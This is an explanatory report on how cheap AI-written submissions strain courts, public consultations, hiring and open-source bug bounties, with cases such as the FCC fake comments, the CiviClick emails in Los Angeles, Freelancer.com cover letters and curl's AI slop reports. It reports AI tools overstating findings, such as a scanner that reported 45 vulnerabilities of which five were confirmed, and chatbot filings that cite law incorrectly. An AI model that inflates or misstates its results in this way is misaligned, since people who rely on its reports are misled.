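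In Wales, Rhondda Cynon Taf council's annual report on social care complaints notes an increase in letters that AI probably wrote, and says other parts of the council have seen the same (Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*). Ceredigion, another Welsh council, changed its complaints policy in response to AI-generated complaints (Wallace (2026), in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*). Neither source shows that AI has led more people to complain.

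German courts describe the extra work that long filings create. One submission in the Schmitz dataset ran to more than 4,000 pages. Statements of claim in Saxony have reached 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). Even at two minutes a page, a judge would need ten hours to read a 300-page claim, before checking any of the rulings it cites.

Judges can't skip the padding, because courts have to examine submissions carefully even when AI wrote them, as NRV (2026), a German judges' association, points out. Hesse's report says that these documents often misstate the facts. When a court asks a question, the claimant may need several reminders before answering, and then send another long AI document that only partly answers it and cites new law incorrectly. Some claimants trust the chatbot's view of the law more than the court's.

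A chatbot is an imperfect substitute for a free lawyer, because a good lawyer cuts a client's story down to what matters and tells the client when a case is hopeless. Hesse's report says that the social courts are losing both services because lawyers earn so little from these cases that few will take them. AI didn't cause the fee problem, but before chatbots, many people who couldn't find a lawyer presumably gave up. Now they can sue without independent advice on their chances.

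Addressing the staff's complaints can also help claimants. The court in Duisburg recognises that people use AI to overcome language barriers and the shortage of lawyers. A claimant who speaks little German may have no other way to explain that her rent is due on Friday. A clear one-page account would serve her and the judge better than 60 pages of legal argument, but she may not know that, and longer documents tend to look more impressive.

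### Do AI-assisted claims succeed?

In the German social court cases, Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI had improved claimants' chances. Success rates in Saxony also appear to have changed little. Claimants there won at least part of what they wanted in 24.4% of urgent rulings, compared with 26.1% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state's press service. With only 905 rulings, that difference could easily be due to chance. The rate has changed much more in the past, rising from 27.1% in 2021 to 37.3% in 2022.

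A slightly lower success rate can still mean that many more people get help. Suppose a court used to issue 1,000 urgent rulings a year and claimants won 26% of them, or 260. If it now issues 1,500 and they win 24.4%, 366 people succeed. The additional 500 rulings produced 106 additional wins, a success rate of 21%. The court has more work and more failed claims, but 106 people have money for food or rent that they would otherwise have had to wait for. (The wins might not all be new, since some of these people could have won an ordinary lawsuit later.)

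Success rates also depend on whether one counts only rulings. In Hesse, judges decided only 22% of ordinary lawsuits by a ruling in 2025, and claimants won fully in 10% of those and partly in another 6%. Most other cases ended when the parties settled, the authority gave way or the claimant withdrew. Sell's national figures for job centres, which include corrections made without a ruling, look much better for claimants. About a third of completed lawsuits in 2025 led to a full or partial correction, as did between a quarter and a third of formal objections, the step before a lawsuit. In 51% of the successful objections, the decisive reason was an error or omission by the authority.

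On those odds, objecting to a decision worth €100 gains the claimant €25 to €33 on average, which may not be worth an evening of writing but is easily worth a few minutes with a chatbot. The new objections may be weaker than the old ones, but claimants would still have reason to file them unless they were far weaker.

None of these rates separates people who used AI from people who didn't. Gelsenkirchen's court says that claimants rarely label AI-written submissions, so judges guess from experience. Judges may recognise mainly the bad ones, since a short, accurate letter written with a chatbot's help gives them no reason to suspect AI. Their impression of AI-assisted claims would then be too negative. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask a random sample of claimants how they wrote their submissions, once the case is over and with a promise that the answer won't affect them. They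 could then compare outcomes among people with similar disputes and no lawyer.

### Which services are most exposed?

The harder-hit services in the dataset include German social courts, British and South Korean civil claims, and objections to property valuations in the Netherlands. In all of them, each request has large consequences, because success is worth money to the claimant or the law obliges staff to process it. These services had also relied on the effort of making a request to hold down demand, and set few limits on the length or number of requests.

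Schmitz and colleagues turn this into a matrix of 13 factors that affect how likely a service is to be flooded and how badly that would harm it. The table gives simplified versions of the factors an agency can check about itself.

| Feature | More exposed | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|
| What a success is worth | A benefit, refund or court award | Very little money |
| Effort before AI | Long forms or legal argument | A few simple questions |
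| Format | Free text of any length | Fixed fields |
| Number of requests | No limit | One per verified person |
| Duty to respond | Staff must examine each one | Staff may group or decline them |
| Budget | Assumes many won't apply | Covers everyone entitled |

Services with complex forms are more exposed to a rise in demand when applying becomes easier, because the forms were holding back more people. Demand can also rise where the process was already simple. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%.

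The damage from a surge in submissions depends mostly on how the recipient has to respond. A minister's office can send one standard reply to 10,000 similar letters, but a court that receives 10,000 similar lawsuits has to consider each claimant's circumstances, and each ruling can lead to an appeal. Public consultations fall somewhere between the two.

Schmitz and colleagues expect courts and tax administration to be among the services most at risk in the near term. Tax offices could receive many more returns even though each person can file only one a year, because some people have never filed a voluntary return for a refund that wasn't worth the trouble. If two million of them start to file, the office gets two million more returns, all within the limit. An agent could also find more deductions for each person, which would give the office more to check and reduce revenue even if every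 deduction were valid.

The matrix is a reasonable checklist, but nobody has yet tested how well it predicts. Schmitz and colleagues based it largely on earlier surges and theory, and they didn't score their own 84 cases on it. A government could test it by scoring all its services now, including those where nobody has complained about AI, and comparing the scores with changes in demand two years later.

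Some features that protect a service today may offer less protection against agents. Forms with fixed fields prevent 300-page submissions, and a complicated login or website can stop an agent that struggles with browsers. As agents get better at using websites, they could submit many more short forms to services that chatbots have barely affected. A benefits office would then receive thousands of additional applications that looked ordinary, without signs of AI use such as invented court rulings.

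## Can public consultations survive when comments cost nothing to write?

Public consultations usually accept free text of any length from anyone, so they are easy to flood, but officials can answer similar comments together.

In the United States, federal agencies usually make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. An agency publishes a proposal with its reasons and opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can add a comment, often for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider the comments, answer the significant ones and explain its final rule. Roughly, a comment is significant if it makes a point that would, if true, give the agency a reason to change the rule. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency ignored such a point.

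Suppose an agency proposes a new safety valve for gas boilers. An engineer writes that the valve freezes shut in cold weather, and 50,000 other people write that they dislike the proposal. The agency has to address the engineer's point in detail but can answer the other 50,000 in a paragraph, because a consultation isn't a vote and its respondents aren't a representative sample of the public.

Volume still matters because it creates political pressure, especially where elected politicians make the decision and see a full inbox as a warning from voters. It also creates work, because somebody has to find the engineer's letter. Reading all 50,000 comments at two minutes each would take one employee most of a year.

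### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) consulted the public on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021).

Broadband for America, a group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign used lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketers, which were supposed to offer gift cards and prize draws to attract people who would add their names. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses instead, according to the investigation's findings in Common Dreams (2021). The comments carried the names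 and personal details of real people who had not consented (Law & Crime).

The campaign paid about 49 cents per fake comment. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud, although they had ignored warning signs. They may have thought they were buying real signatures. A contractor hired to deliver a set number of comments can save money by inventing them, whatever its client intends.

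A college student in California sent the FCC about 7.7 million more comments, in favour of keeping the net neutrality rules (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). At one minute each, typing them would have taken more than 60 years of full-time work. Money and ordinary software could therefore replace human effort well before language models could write a letter.

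Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million, about as much as the industry had spent on the campaign. By then the repeal had been in force for nearly three years. The firms had worked on more than 100 other campaigns, which produced another million fake comments and over 3.5 million fake signatures, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

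Analysts could detect these crude campaigns by searching for matching text, because many comments repeated the same passages or swapped synonyms within one template. Some people also found their own names in the docket on comments they had not written.

### When every letter is different

Software that detects duplicates looks for long runs of words that two comments share. It can reduce 20,000 copies of a form letter to one letter and a count. If a language model writes each letter afresh, with a different opening, family and heating bill, the letters have no long runs in common.

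Newer software can group comments by meaning instead. This helps staff with the reading, but similar meaning isn't good evidence that one organiser was behind many letters in the way that copied wording used to be. If 500 neighbours independently worry about the price of a new boiler, their letters will also be similar in meaning.

Officials have failed to spot letters like these. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them. Takemura mentions the case in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, an account of a much larger one. The commissioners found out because they wrote back, but few people could reply to 20,000 emails.

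Sometimes the text still looks suspicious. When the Japanese government consulted in 2025 on whether married couples could keep separate surnames, it received over 30 times as many comments as in the previous round, and more than 90% were negative. Members of its expert panel noticed awkward wording and recurring phrases (Adnkronos' *Govt Flooded with Public Comments against Dual Surnames* (2025)). A campaigner for separate surnames suspected coordination, but the oddities don't show who wrote the comments or whether AI was involved. Staff also can't tell from the comments they catch how often they are fooled. To estimate that, they need to contact a random sample of senders, including those whose comments look normal.

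### Gas heaters in California

The air quality regulator for greater Los Angeles proposed fees and sales targets to shift buyers from gas heaters to electric heat pumps, and estimated that the cleaner air would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Its proposals usually attract fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 in opposition. In June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, against its staff's recommendation (Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026)).

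A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, but he didn't say who had paid for the campaign.

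The regulator contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Five answered, of whom two confirmed their email and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people who hadn't sent their email could be from about 15% to 95%. The low end would still mean 3,000 emails sent without consent. But the five probably weren't a random sample, since someone surprised to hear of an email in their name may be more likely to reply, or may delete the regulator's query as spam. At the same response rate, the regulator would have to contact about 3,400 people to get 100 answers.

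The regulator had other reasons for suspicion. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, and one email thanked the regulator's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written.

CiviClick's chief executive told Takemura that the company had not used AI in this campaign. He had earlier said that it reached its total by contacting more than half a million people. That would mean about 4% of them sent a message, which isn't implausible. Some of the letters may have come from willing residents, while others used people's names without permission. Nobody has established what part AI played, though that makes little difference to the people who were impersonated.

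It is also unclear whether the emails decided the vote. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink said they made "a massive difference", though as a consultant Klink has reason to say so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting worried about costs. But the margin was only two votes, so even a small influence could have mattered.

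The board sent the proposals back to a committee without a timetable. Staff began considering a secure comment portal and a more aggressive check on the letters. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's Attorney General to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

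A campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area needed far fewer letters. The regulator there was planning to phase out gas water heaters, which would eventually affect 2.8 million homes. A software company that uses AI submitted at least 85 letters on behalf of a business group called the Bay Area Council. Takemura reports that ten of the named senders denied writing them. In spring 2026 the regulator's staff recommended a one-year delay. Green (2026) found in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron had given the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, though the council didn't say what the money was for.

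Among 22 million comments, 85 extra ones would probably go unnoticed, but at a local body that usually receives a handful, they can look like widespread local opposition. Local officials are also less likely to have specialists who can examine email records. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) notes that officials in Ohio and elsewhere have reported waves of apparently fake comments against renewable energy.

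### Japan, Germany and England

In Japan's consultation on its national energy plan, the senders seem to have been real people who knew what they were sending. The industry ministry found that 46 people had each submitted at least ten comments, for a total of 3,940, an average of about 86 each. Most opposed nuclear power, and the ministry believed the senders had used AI to produce variations. Scrapbox's *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025) quotes these findings from the newspaper Sankei.

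The 46 people accounted for about a tenth of all comments, so the total must have been around 40,000. Limiting everyone to one comment would have removed almost all of the 46 people's comments but left about 36,000 from others. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the authorities instead blocked some submissions by network address and dismissed responses in batches. Dismissing a batch is reasonable if somebody has read enough of it to know it contains nothing new.

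When the Japanese government considered revising its public comment system, the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group that opposes nuclear power, argued in *Government’s alarming revision of the public comment system* (2025) that the real aim was to exclude people's opinions. The government had complained about identical comments, AI-written comments and comments that just said "No". A one-word comment is a very different problem from an AI-written one, since it takes a second to read and is probably sincere. CNIC also argues that comments rarely change a plan because officials have already settled the draft with interested parties (Arab News Japan). If that is right, a flood of comments does less damage than the ministry fears, because comments already had little influence.

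German environmental reviews, which ask the public about the likely effects of projects, have received more and longer comments. Officials have also dismissed responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues don't report whether anyone commented under other people's names. A long comment that cites an invented study about bats is more work for a reviewer than a short objection to the project, because the reviewer has to find out whether the study exists.

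English councils have seen the same two changes in consultations on local plans, which set out where homes and businesses may go. Some now use AI to analyse whether comments are favourable. This is poorly suited to the last stage of the process, where the question is whether the plan is legal and sound rather than whether people like it. The tone of a letter doesn't show whether it raises a relevant problem, such as the council's failure to check the flood map.

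The strain on consultations has been modest so far. Schmitz and colleagues judge it smaller than the strain from earlier mass comment campaigns, and they think the batch dismissals worked. The dismissals did handle the workload, but a council that clears its backlog may still be wrong about what its residents think.

### Who can comment now

Making comments easier to write helps many people. Before chatbots, anyone writing a serious comment on an air-quality rule had to find the docket, read perhaps hundreds of pages and work out which parts the agency could still change. A gas company pays lawyers to do this, but a tenant with asthma, who has as much at stake as anyone, would probably never have heard of the consultation. A chatbot can explain the proposal to her in ten minutes and help her describe what her heater does to the air in her flat.

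Her comment may also be more useful than the form letter she might otherwise have signed, because it contains a fact the agency didn't have. The same applies to people who write poorly or don't speak the official language. If the effort of commenting was mainly keeping these people out, officials got a distorted picture when there were fewer comments, and a rise in comments partly corrects it.

The California cases are consistent with this. The harm there came from attributing letters to people who hadn't agreed to them, which the lead generators did in 2017 without any AI. An agency should therefore ask whether the named person chose to send the comment, which matters much more than who or what drafted it.

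Some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-generated comments, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Even a perfect detector of AI text would delete a tenant's genuine letter if it was written with AI and keep a forged letter typed by hand.

However, wider access won't automatically be fair. The 46 Japanese commenters had the same freedom to comment as everyone else, but they took up as much of the docket as nearly 4,000 people who wrote once. If officials respond to volume, the people most willing to automate their comments will have the most influence.

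### Answering arguments instead of counting letters

Officials can remove much of the incentive to flood a consultation by grouping comments by argument and answering each argument once. This fits what American law already requires. If 20,000 letters contain 40 arguments, the agency writes 40 answers, and another 20,000 letters repeating those arguments require no new ones.

A campaign could respond by generating arguments instead of letters. If a model produces 400 plausible objections, each with a technical claim that takes an expert four hours to check, a single sender has given the agency 1,600 hours of work. The agency could reasonably ask commenters for a copy of any study they cite, since anyone who has read the study can easily provide it and nobody can provide one that a chatbot invented.

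Sorting comments by argument also loses information about how many people a rule would affect. If a rule would close a bus route, it matters whether three people or 3,000 use it to get to hospital. But the agency can measure this better by counting passengers than letters.

AI can do much of the sorting. In *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Public Comments on Japan's Environmental Plans*, Ishii and Kameda (2025) used ChatGPT to examine 382 comments on a national environmental plan and the government's replies. They linked 84 of the comments (22%) to changes in the plan's text, and the government's replies to those comments were more meaningful by their measure. This is some evidence against CNIC's pessimism, although a linked change could be as small as a corrected phrase. If agencies published such links, people could see that one good argument has more effect than a hundred copies of the same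 comment.

American agencies have gone further in using AI, though not always sensibly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarises a warning from former officials that courts could overturn rules made this way. The law requires agencies to reason their way to a decision, and agencies generally can't explain how an AI system reached a conclusion.

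A flood of comments also distorts a tally of support and opposition. An agency that uses AI to produce such a tally makes it easier for a campaign to affect the results.

The legal risk probably depends on what the AI does. If it only groups comments and a person reads examples from each group, the agency can still give its own reasons. But an engineer's letter about a frozen valve could be grouped with 5,000 complaints about cost and go unread. Checking a random 500 of 20,000 comments by hand would have only a 2.5% chance of catching it. A better safeguard is to publish the groups before the decision, so that the engineer can look up her comment and object.

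### Checking who sent it

California has tried to define in law who may comment. SB 1159, which became law on 30 September 2026, excludes AI systems from the definition of a "person" in several acts on public records and public meetings (GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026)). No legislator voted against it in the final votes (LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026)). Senator Christopher Cabaldon, the bill's author, said in a California State Senate press release that it would protect real Californians from "special interest groups armed with expensive bot armies".

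The law lets an agency disregard a comment that a program sends on its own behalf, but the letters in Los Angeles all carried human names, so the agency would still have to discover that a comment was sent under someone else's name. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would create barriers without doing much about fraud, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They seem right about fraud. To limit the barriers, the analysis recommended an amendment to protect people who use AI to help them comment.

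An identity check would do more to prevent the use of stolen names, but it could also deter honest people from commenting. A refinery worker who supports stricter pollution rules may not want the refinery to know, and an immigrant without papers may not want any agency to have her address. The agency can verify a name and then publish the comment without it, but the commenter has to trust the agency to keep the name secret. Completing a check also takes time, which puts back some of the effort that chatbots removed.

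The table compares the main measures against three kinds of campaign. In the last, an organiser drafts the letters but every sender agrees.

| Measure | Invented or stolen names | One person, many comments | Many willing senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer each argument once | Repetition gains nothing | Repetition gains nothing | Repetition gains nothing |
| One comment per verified person | Blocks most | Leaves one | Lets all through |
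| Ask a random sample of senders | Reveals it, if enough people reply | Sender confirms | Senders confirm |
| Screen out AI text | Misses hand-written fakes | Misses hand-written copies | Removes honest comments too |

It would be wrong to block the last kind of campaign, because people have signed petitions written by others for centuries, and they mean them. But officials should not assume that 20,000 signers each researched the subject independently.

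A light check could be enough for most consultations. Anyone could comment without proving who they are, and officials would consider every argument, but only comments from verified senders would count in any total the agency published or showed to its board. The refinery worker could then make her case anonymously, and comments sent under stolen names would not add to the total.

### Asking a random panel

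Officials who want to know what the public thinks can ask a panel of people chosen at random. If the Los Angeles regulator, which serves more than 17 million people, chose a panel this way, an organiser with 20,000 letters would have no better chance of a place than anyone else. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 randomly selected members and a chair. In 2017 it recommended ending the country's constitutional near-ban on abortion, and voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

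Panels suit questions of value, such as whether cleaner air is worth a more expensive heater. But a panel of 100 people drawn from 17 million is unlikely to include the engineer who knows about the valve, and an open docket is still the best way to reach her.

A panel is also expensive, so an agency can't hold one for every minor rule. Many people decline the invitation, and those who accept may have more free time or more interest in politics. Organisers can correct for age, income and education, but less easily for interest in politics. Campaigners who no longer gain anything by sending large numbers of comments may instead try to influence the panel's briefing papers and expert witnesses, where persuading one official could have more effect than 20,000 emails.

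## What happens when a careful application no longer shows that the sender is serious?

An employer choosing among fifty applicants needs to know something about them, whereas an agency can answer a good argument about gas boilers without knowing anything about the person who sent it. A letter that took an hour to write used to help the employer choose, because people who didn't want the job, or couldn't do it, rarely bothered to write one.

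*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard explanation. Employers can't see how good applicants are before hiring them, so they look at things applicants choose to do that take time, effort or money, such as getting a degree. Employers learn from these choices only if better workers can do such things more easily. If they are equally hard for everyone, all applicants make the same choice and employers learn nothing.

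### When only the better worker writes

Suppose a skilled freelancer's work is worth $200 to a client and a less skilled freelancer's is worth $100. Clients can't tell them apart, but they pay $200 to anyone whose letter deals with the details of the job. The skilled freelancer understands the job, so writing this letter takes $60 worth of their time. The less skilled freelancer has to look everything up, so it takes $120 worth of theirs.

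A good letter raises the pay from $100 to $200. The skilled freelancer writes one and has $140 left after the cost of writing it. The less skilled freelancer would lose $20 by writing one, so they don't, and earn $100. Clients are right to believe that good letters come from skilled freelancers as long as a letter costs the skilled freelancer less than $100 and the less skilled one more than $100.

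Now suppose an AI tool cuts both costs by 95%, to $3 and $6. Both freelancers write good letters, so clients reduce what they pay to the applicants' average value, which is $150 if half of them are skilled. Neither freelancer can safely stop writing, because clients would take a missing letter as a bad sign. The economist Judd Kessler, whom Narayanan quotes, says that the tailored letter "became a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

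| | Skilled freelancer is left with | Less skilled freelancer is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Costly letters, which only the skilled write | $140 | $100 |
| Cheap letters, half of applicants skilled | $147 | $144 |
| Cheap letters, one in five skilled | $117 | $114 |

When half the applicants are skilled, both skilled and unskilled freelancers gain from losing the signal, because nobody has to spend $60 to prove their skill. Spence also found that signalling can leave both groups worse off than if nobody signalled. When skilled applicants are rarer, losing the signal leaves them worse off. The example doesn't count the harm to clients who need a skilled freelancer but hire an unskilled one.

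Clients could ask for more, such as twenty tailored letters. At $3 each for the skilled freelancer and $6 for the less skilled one, these would cost $60 and $120, which separates the two again. A signal can therefore still work after it becomes cheaper if better workers keep their advantage and clients can ask for a harder version. But there is a limit to how well a letter can be tailored. And if one click costs both freelancers the same few cents, requiring enough letters to deter the less skilled one would also deter the skilled one.

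*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models the stage in between, when workers can buy part of their signal from an AI system. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy nothing and work harder than before, because other people's purchases raise the standard they have to beat.

### Five million cover letters

The best evidence on real applications comes from Freelancer.com, where clients post short jobs and freelancers bid for them with a price and a letter. On 19 April 2023, the site added a button that wrote a letter tailored to the job, which the freelancer could edit or send unchanged. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after.

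Researchers usually can't tell who used AI, but this site logged each click on the button, which only freelancers on certain paid membership plans had. Clients couldn't see a freelancer's plan or clicks. To estimate the button's effect, Cui and colleagues compared changes among 3,853 freelancers who had access with changes among 14,395 who didn't. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so they had to assume GPT-4's effect had settled by the time the button appeared.

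Each letter received a score for how closely its distinctive words matched the job post. The measure is crude, since a letter could score well by repeating the post, but it predicted success before the AI writing button launched. A score one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher was associated with a 17% better chance of winning the job. Using the button raised scores by 1.3 standard deviations, and people who had written generic letters gained the most. Freelancers sent more than three quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the button.

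After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats with the client) weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the button, but also by 36% for letters from freelancers who didn't click it. Some of those freelancers may have used ChatGPT instead, but people who still wrote every word themselves probably got less credit for tailoring their letters.

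Clients began to rely more on freelancers' work history. The link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past reviews, grew 22% stronger. The link between the score and final offers didn't change noticeably, so reputation became more important mainly in deciding whom to talk to.

It is much less certain that the button helped the people who used it. Narayanan lists a 51% increase in their callbacks, a figure from an earlier draft of the study. In the November 2026 version, Cui and colleagues estimate that using the button raised callbacks by 44% and that having access to it raised them by 5.2%. They now call this evidence only suggestive, because the result might not hold if the two groups' callback rates would have diverged without the button.

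The number of applications didn't surge, probably because Freelancer.com limits how many bids each member can make, from six a month on the free plan to 100 or more on the plans with the button. The letters still lost much of their value. A cap like arXiv's can protect the people who read submissions from overload, but it doesn't make a polished submission more informative.

### Who gets hired instead

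Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that clients filled, the share that freelancers completed, or wages. These figures could stay the same even if different people got the work.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined that possibility with data on coding jobs from the same site. Before language models spread, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Clients had good reason to value tailored letters, because they reflected effort, which predicted whether the freelancer would finish the job. After language models spread, the letters no longer predicted this.

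Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the earlier market and removed the letters from it. In the simulation, clients hired the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able freelancers tend to charge more, so they lose work when clients can compare only prices and profiles. The combined gains of clients and freelancers fell by 1%, though clients gained slightly because wages dropped by 5%.

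Those hiring changes are simulated, and ability is estimated from the effort freelancers put into their letters and the prices they asked. Someone who wrote careful letters because she had a free afternoon could therefore count as able. The figures on completed jobs are better evidence that the letters had contained real information. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas freelancers in Cui and colleagues' data used the button for only 17% of letters, which may be one reason actual wages didn't fall.

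*Labor market signals* (Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters. Recruiters valued good human-written letters more when they learned that applicants were using AI. This helps a careful writer only if the recruiter can tell that a person wrote the letter.

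### Bug reports at curl

Reporting a security flaw used to require studying the code, finding the mistake and explaining how to trigger it. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying for such reports in 2019. By July 2025 they had paid more than $90,000 for reports of 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

By then, however, only about 5% of that year's reports were genuine. About 20% were obvious AI slop, so most of the worthless reports were not clearly written by AI. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about two reports arrived each week. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece, and some of those people had only three hours a week for curl.

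Stenberg added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. According to the software news site LWN, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes other maintainers who also closed their reward schemes or banned people who sent bad AI reports.

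The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, Stenberg said that 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, a share at or above the level before AI. Reports were also arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and by May there was more than one a day, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026).

Suppose three people each spend an hour checking every report. In July 2025 the team spent 60 person-hours on checking for every real vulnerability it found. As reports improved, that fell to about 20 by spring 2026. The team's workload still grew, because its total checking time rose from six person-hours a week to at least 21, and it then had to fix the vulnerabilities it found.

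Removing the reward may have driven away people hoping for easy money. Bugcrowd's schemes still paid, and most of the reports in its surge that March were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. But better AI tools probably mattered too. When Stenberg asked informally, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same change as curl.

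Banning AI reports would now be a mistake. Stenberg writes, in a series of posts that includes *curl on OSS-Scanner*, that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before November 2026 involved AI to some extent. One, from an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner, revealed a flaw that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated so severe. Bugcrowd's *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* also opposes a ban, partly because nobody can reliably detect AI text.

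AI still overstates its findings. In November the same scanner reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl, and the team confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the weakness it described.

A demonstration is more useful than a well-written report. Stenberg asks reporters for a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. AI can write one in a prompt or two, so a reproducer no longer shows much effort, but it can't trigger a nonexistent flaw when the maintainers run it on their own copy of curl. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits this kind of mechanical check for the success of XBOW, an AI tool that reported 285 vulnerabilities and topped the American ranking on HackerOne, the platform curl uses. The reproducer still meets Spence's condition for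 a signal because it is much easier to produce when the claim is true, even if neither kind of sender does much work.

A reproducer doesn't show whether the flaw matters, so people still have to judge that. Curl's maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Since 26 October they have handled less serious flaws in public so that outsiders can help, even though attackers can read about those flaws before a fix is ready. They have also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

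### Code from strangers

Open-source projects also accept code from outsiders, who submit proposed changes called pull requests. Maintainers often spend longer helping a beginner with a first pull request than it would take to write the change themselves. They do it partly because some beginners stay and become maintainers, and the work a beginner put into the request was a sign that they might do the same.

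In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) argue that AI contributions weaken the trust open source depends on. They cite a finding by CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, that AI-written pull requests contain 1.7 times as many problems as human-written ones. Even good code may now come from someone who can't answer questions about it and doesn't plan to return.

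The project behind Ghostty, a terminal program, now requires contributors to disclose AI use and understand what they submit, and it penalises low-effort AI work. Contributors can lie about using AI, as they can at curl. It is easier to check whether they understand the code, because a maintainer can ask why the change works, but they can use a chatbot to answer if the question is in writing.

### Polished papers

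Scholars who read each other's papers have a similar complaint. In *The unwritten and the unread*, the law professor Sag describes reading 60 to 80 submissions to two academic meetings in a year. Only one struck him as pure slop, but many showed what he took to be signs of AI drafting. Clumsy prose used to help him spot authors who hadn't read the literature, and now he has to find that out from the argument itself.

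This is one reader's impression, and direct evidence on how well polish used to predict a paper's quality is thinner than the evidence on cover letters. AI has also not made all academic writing better. The O'Reilly essay on scarcity cites research in the journal Organization Science that found submissions had risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared, while writing quality had declined.

Sag worries about what economists call a market for lemons, a term from a model of used-car sales. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, if readers trust every well-written paper less because some lack substance, authors have less reason to take care, and the distrust becomes more justified.

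### Track records, referrals and live tests

When readers can learn less from an application's text, they look for evidence that is harder to produce on demand. An employer can check past work, ask a trusted contact to recommend someone, or watch the applicant do part of the job.

A track record is the easiest of these to check, but Galdin and Silbert estimate that the traits clients could see on a profile, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. A client who replaces letters with reviews therefore loses information. Reviews may show that someone is reliable, but a client who relies on them will miss most of the good people who haven't had many jobs.

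Newcomers have no reviews, and they need jobs to get reviews. Before the button arrived, about 0.6% of bids in Cui and colleagues' data won the job. At that rate, a member on the free plan who used all six bids every month could expect to wait more than two years for a first job. Newcomers probably do worse than average, and a letter tailored to the job was one of the few ways they could improve their chances.

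Relying on reputation can also hurt the institution. Most reports to projects like curl come from first-time senders, so accepting reports only from known researchers would turn away most of them. But when accounts are free, a spammer who loses one can open another and look exactly like an honest beginner.

Referrals, such as arXiv's endorsements, let an established person vouch for a newcomer. They work well for a student whose supervisor is known in the field, but a self-taught programmer with no contacts there may have no one to ask, however good her code is.

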